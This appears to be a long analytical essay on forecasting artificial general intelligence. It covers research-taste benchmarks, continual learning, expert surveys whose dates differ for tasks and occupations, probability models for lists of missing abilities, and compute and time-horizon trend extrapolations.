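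In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Wang reran the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored about at chance, and one scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, someone guessing will score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20. The best model's original result was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the score below chance may be bad luck. But none of the models came close to the human figure, so they do have a weakness on this test.

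The most likely reason for the disagreement is a difference in feedback. In TasteVal, the model sees the results of one experiment before it chooses the next, and performance is measured by results on the problem itself. A model judging proposals sees no results and is scored against expert opinion, on which people agree only about three-quarters of the time. Companies can train models on the first kind of judgement much more easily than on the second. But the subjects and the experts also differed, so this explanation needs a test that varies only the feedback.

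### Learning after release

*Continual learning*, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training ends, would remove much of the need for prepared practice. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes divided opinion on it in 2025. Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

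With less than a month of the year left, that prediction looks wrong. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said in late November that models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work, although he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Products use substitutes, such as a chatbot that can save notes about its user and reread them later, or a coding agent that can keep a file of a project's rules. Written notes work for anything people can put into words. The biologist could write that her laboratory stains its slides purple, but she might struggle to describe what makes one purple dot look wrong.

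A few products do change the model itself. In 2025 the programming tool Cursor began retraining its model for suggesting a user's next edit. It did this several times a day, based on whether people accepted the suggestions. This is learning from experience, but one shared model was learning one narrow skill from hundreds of millions of requests a day, whereas a new employee has to learn many skills from a few corrections.

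Sutton and Javed think forgetting is "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital. Their remedy gives every weight its own rate of change. They also defend the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If they are right, no collection of simulated offices will ever be complete.

### Where the breadth came from

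The scores of systems in use can't settle whether general learning or a long series of targeted additions produced them. Suppose a model always succeeds at tasks it has effectively practised, which make up a share $c$ of a test, and succeeds at the rest with probability $g$. Its score is

$$s = c + (1-c)\,g$$

A score of 41.3% could come from $c = 40\%$ and $g = 2\%$, which would describe a model with many skills and almost no ability beyond them. It could also come from $c = 5\%$ and $g = 38\%$, in which case the model would handle many problems that are new to it. A rising score doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a company can raise either number.

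Outsiders can't estimate $c$, because AI companies keep their training data secret. The companies pay four or five times as much for an environment that no competitor can use, and they build more environments in-house partly to hide their priorities. Even suppliers often don't know how customers use their environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to tell whether customers used his company's environments for reinforcement learning or to generate examples for a model to imitate.

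The companies could learn more by recording how much training each new skill requires. If the amount keeps falling as the models gain skills, even for skills unlike the earlier ones, the models are becoming more general. If it stays level, the companies are only adding skills one at a time.

Erdil's prediction about video games would make a reasonable public test. Steam adds more than 10,000 games a year, far too many for anyone to build practice tasks for each one. Most reuse controls and rules from older games, so the informative cases would be unusual games released after the model finished training.

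## What surveys and forecasts assume about tasks and whole jobs

Only the AI companies could record whether each new skill makes the next one easier to develop, so outsiders who forecast AGI have to make assumptions about how skills add up. One large survey asked AI researchers for a forecast in two different ways and got answers 69 years apart.

### Every task and every job

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed 20,066 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. It offered them $50 each and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15% (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

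Chance decided which questions each person saw. One group of 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group of 774 estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Both questions told people to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". AI Impacts had asked the same two questions in 2016 and 2022. These are the years by which the pooled forecasts gave a 50% chance:

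| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Random assignment should have given the two groups much the same opinions on average, so the gap must come from the questions.

On the face of it, there should be no gap, because an occupation consists of tasks and is arguably one big task itself, so a machine that can do every task can do every job. But the respondents may have taken a "task" to be something small and well defined, such as the washing of sheets or ordering of food in a housekeeper's job. If so, they expected machines to take 24 years to be able to do all the pieces of every job and another 69 to put them together, which is roughly what opponents of piecemeal work believe.

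### What else could explain the gap

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ. They point out that they told people to assume science would continue without major disruption when asking about tasks, but not when asking about occupations. They also asked about occupations after asking about four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), which may have made people think of harder work. In the 2024 version of the paper, they added that people may have included physical work only when thinking about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

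A former AI Impacts employee went through these explanations in *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* and found none completely satisfactory. The former employee doubts that most people read the questions closely enough for the clause about disruption to matter, and their best guess is that the gap has something to do with what people imagine a task to be.

There is some odd support for the idea that people answered about adoption. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, wrote that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's instruction. If a published review can get this wrong, so can a researcher hurrying through a questionnaire. (Language models drafted most of the review before people checked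 it, so the slip may not have been a human one.)

The method of calculation may also have stretched the gap. Half the respondents gave the chance of reaching the milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so any date beyond 50 years for these people came from the curve. With the simplest curve of the type they used, in which the yearly chance stays constant, someone who gives a 30% chance within 50 years reaches even odds after 97 years, while someone who gives 20% reaches them after 155. A difference of 10 percentage points therefore moves the date by 58 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement calls. One way of pooling the two questions gives a single date of 2073.

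Even changes in wording that shouldn't matter had large effects. On the question about tasks, people who estimated the probability by fixed years gave a 50% chance within 34 years, while those who estimated the year for a fixed probability gave a 50% chance within 17.

So the gap is weak evidence that joining tasks into jobs will take decades, and better evidence that AI researchers had no settled view of how tasks make up a job. The essay's proposal to ask the same people both questions would help a good deal, because anyone who still gave dates far apart could explain why.

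The forecasts for single tasks give another reason for caution. Respondents thought AI would need 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and 17 years to install the wiring in a new house. Three years later, AI had settled long-standing open problems such as the Unique Games Conjecture, while robots still had trouble with laundry. The 27-year forecast was also longer than the survey's 24-year forecast for *every* task, although mostly different people answered the two questions. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, more people chose computing and mathematics than any other field.

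### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The Forecasting Research Institute put different questions to its panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as a person.

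The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, the probability reaches 50% in about 2057.

This definition counts tasks within each job and allows the system to fail at a tenth of them. If a job has 100 tasks, the system could fail at ten and still meet the definition, but never finish the job alone. So the panel's date is weak evidence of when machines could replace whole workers, even though the definition mentions occupations.

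The panel was also too cautious in a much shorter-term forecast. Its experts expected the longest task that AI could do with 80% reliability, as measured by METR's method, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked more directly about method in a survey for its panel's March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

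The respondents answered before the report came out, when the longest time horizon METR had measured, at 50% success, was about an hour. It has since grown to about a working week. That makes the majority's confidence seem less justified, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Developers have made models bigger, but they have also trained them in large numbers of purpose-built environments, which Patel takes as a sign that the models can't learn as people do. It is unclear whether this training counts as scaling up the approaches of early 2025, since OpenAI had already released its first model trained to reason by reinforcement learning in September 2024. Models also still can't learn lastingly from experience, an ability many of the doubters would have called essential.

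The 76% who doubted scaling did not necessarily think AGI could be assembled from parts. Some may have thought that current models lack a few components, and others that they are the wrong kind of system.

### Forecasting from a list of missing abilities

People who think that components are missing often forecast by listing them. Such a list might contain five problems:

- Hierarchical planning, or breaking a goal into goals within goals. Preparing the spare room includes getting clean sheets, which includes emptying the washing machine.
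- Continual learning.
- Learning from video, which has no ready-made units like words for a model to predict.
- Learning from a few examples instead of thousands.
- Reliability.

The forecaster estimates when researchers will solve each problem and expects AGI when they have solved the last. Suppose each has an even chance of being solved within five years. If the five are independent, the chance of solving all of them in that time is

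$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03$$

or about 3%. If a single advance would solve all five, the chance is 50%. The forecaster's opinion of each problem is the same in both cases.

The problems may be only partly independent. In this table each problem still has an even chance of being solved, but one shared advance might solve them all. Without that advance, they are independent.

| Chance of the shared advance within five years | Chance that all five are solved |
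|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% |

Once a shared advance is at all likely, its probability nearly determines the answer, and separate estimates for the five problems add almost nothing. Dates are just as sensitive. If each problem has a constant chance of falling in any given year, the time $t$ at which all five reach even odds satisfies

$$\left(1-2^{-t/5}\right)^5 = 0.5$$

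which gives nearly 15 years for independent problems, compared with five for problems that fall together.

Foundation models are a precedent for one advance solving several problems, since a single method took over translation, summarising and much else. The items on the list also overlap, since the ability to learn well from a few examples would make continual learning easier. But the overlap is incomplete, as planning and reliability have improved greatly since 2023 while continual learning has not kept up.

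A list can also have the wrong items. It usually leaves out integration, which means joining the abilities together. If integration is a sixth problem with an independent 50% chance, the two extreme answers fall by half, to 1.6% and 25%. Other items may be unnecessary. People born blind are generally intelligent, so learning from video can't be strictly required, though it may be useful for training robots.

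### Why the lists grow

The 2023 essay *The AI Progress Paradox* also describes how people discover the full extent of some tasks only by working on them, so progress raises the estimate of how much remains. Driverless cars had to stay in lane before they could encounter debris on the road, and they had to drive many miles before they came across emergency crews. Nobody seems to have predicted that people would stop the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into wet concrete.

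The effect on a forecast depends on how quickly new problems appear. If every solved problem reveals $r$ new ones on average, and the new ones do the same, a list of five grows to an expected total of

$$\frac{5}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.5$ the total is 10, and with $r = 0.8$ it is 25. If $r$ is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. Nobody has measured $r$ for AGI, and a forecaster who leaves it out in effect assumes it is zero.

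Critics of AI are often accused of moving the goalposts when they add to a list. The essay defends them with the example of chess. Early researchers expected that a computer that could play chess would have mastered thinking, because the only chess players they knew were people. Then programs won by searching through moves, which showed that chess was a poor test of thinking. The essay makes the same point about GPT-4, which passed a biology exam that seemed to require a lot of reasoning. The essay suggests that shallow reasoning and a huge store of facts were enough to pass.

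Revising a list is fair when a machine passes a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure, but the critic should be able to say what a machine with that ability could do. For example, a chess machine that could really think should have been able to learn another game from its rules, and Deep Blue couldn't. Critics are being unfair if they replace each item as soon as a machine manages it and can't name any result that would change their minds.

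By this standard, the essay holds up well, because it made a claim that could be proved wrong. It observed that language models had succeeded only at tasks that need no background knowledge of a workplace and that a person could finish in minutes without revising. Models can now do software projects that take people days, so the limit on length and revision has largely gone. The need for background knowledge remains, as Patel's biologist example shows. Driverless taxis, which the essay called "not ready for prime time", now run regularly in several cities.

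A forecaster can keep the criteria from shifting by fixing the tests in advance, as Metaculus did in 2020. But a machine might pass them all by some route nobody thought of and still not be generally intelligent. Refusing to revise the list therefore risks the first-step fallacy, though a forecaster who revises it too freely may never admit success.

### Counting tasks

A forecaster can measure how many real tasks AI already does instead of listing what is missing. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI's attempts at these tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the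 trend continues, the best models will do most such tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

Mertens and colleagues also compared two patterns of progress. In a "crashing wave", AI suddenly becomes good at a narrow set of tasks, while in a "rising tide" it improves steadily at many tasks together. They found mostly rising tides. This is evidence against treating abilities as independent, at least for written work, because separate breakthroughs would have produced more sudden jumps in particular tasks. But the study covered only tasks that language models can attempt, so it can't show whether abilities the models lack will also arrive together.

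Workers judged each task separately, so the forecast doesn't cover how tasks combine into a job. Extending it to whole jobs requires a further assumption. If a job has 20 such tasks, failures are independent and nobody corrects them, a success rate of 88% to 97% per task means completing the whole job between about 8% and 54% of the time.

### Extending a general trend

A different kind of forecast starts with the resources behind AI. For Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report first released in June, the basic trend is effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. They multiply three yearly rates of growth, for hardware per dollar, spending and algorithms:

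$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

They round this down to tenfold a year, so another decade of the same growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Cotra used anchors to turn a trend of this kind into a date by estimating how much computation would be enough. Genewein and colleagues don't do this. They say abilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, or each equal step might take ten times as much compute as the last, and nobody can be sure which.

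Integration enters through their definitions. They call a system AGI if it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and they base their idea of intelligence on a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the report's authors:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is an agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the reward the agent can expect to earn there. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. This formula scores a complete agent in complete environments, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues score separate abilities and add them up. If the agent's vision and planning don't work together, it earns little reward in environments that require both.

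However, the formula gives simple environments much more weight. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe than another gets $1/2^{100}$ of its weight. A household takes far more bits to describe than a board game, so an agent could fail in every household and hardly lower its score. Genewein and colleagues use the formula only as an idealisation, and they expect real progress to be uneven.

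One of their forecasts does not depend on integration improving. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year, so work that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $1,000 worth in ten years. Whatever AI can do now would become cheap, but people might still have to do many other cognitive tasks, which would then slow the rest of the work.

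The AI Futures Project has a model that does give dates. The project is led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who made the argument about engines and birds. The version of the model released at the end of 2025 extends METR's time horizon until the modellers judge it long enough for AI to replace all the programmers at an AI company. It then estimates how much faster research would go, and when AI would also become better than people at choosing experiments. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the group updated its forecast in November in response to METR's latest results.

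In this model, a belief that integration is hard mostly takes the form of a longer required horizon. That makes surprisingly little difference. Suppose the horizon is now one working week and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's new tasks suggest:

| Horizon required | Time until AI reaches it |
|---|---|
| One working year | 20 months |
| Ten working years | 32 months |
| A hundred working years | 44 months |

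Making the required project ten times longer delays the forecast by only a year. Someone who lists integration as a separate unsolved problem would allow for a much longer delay, perhaps an indefinite one. The trend forecast is right if agents learn to handle long, loosely defined work through the same steady progress that took them from tasks lasting minutes to tasks lasting a week. METR's tasks that depend on judgement are the most relevant test so far, but there are still too few to show whether the horizon for that kind of work is growing as fast.
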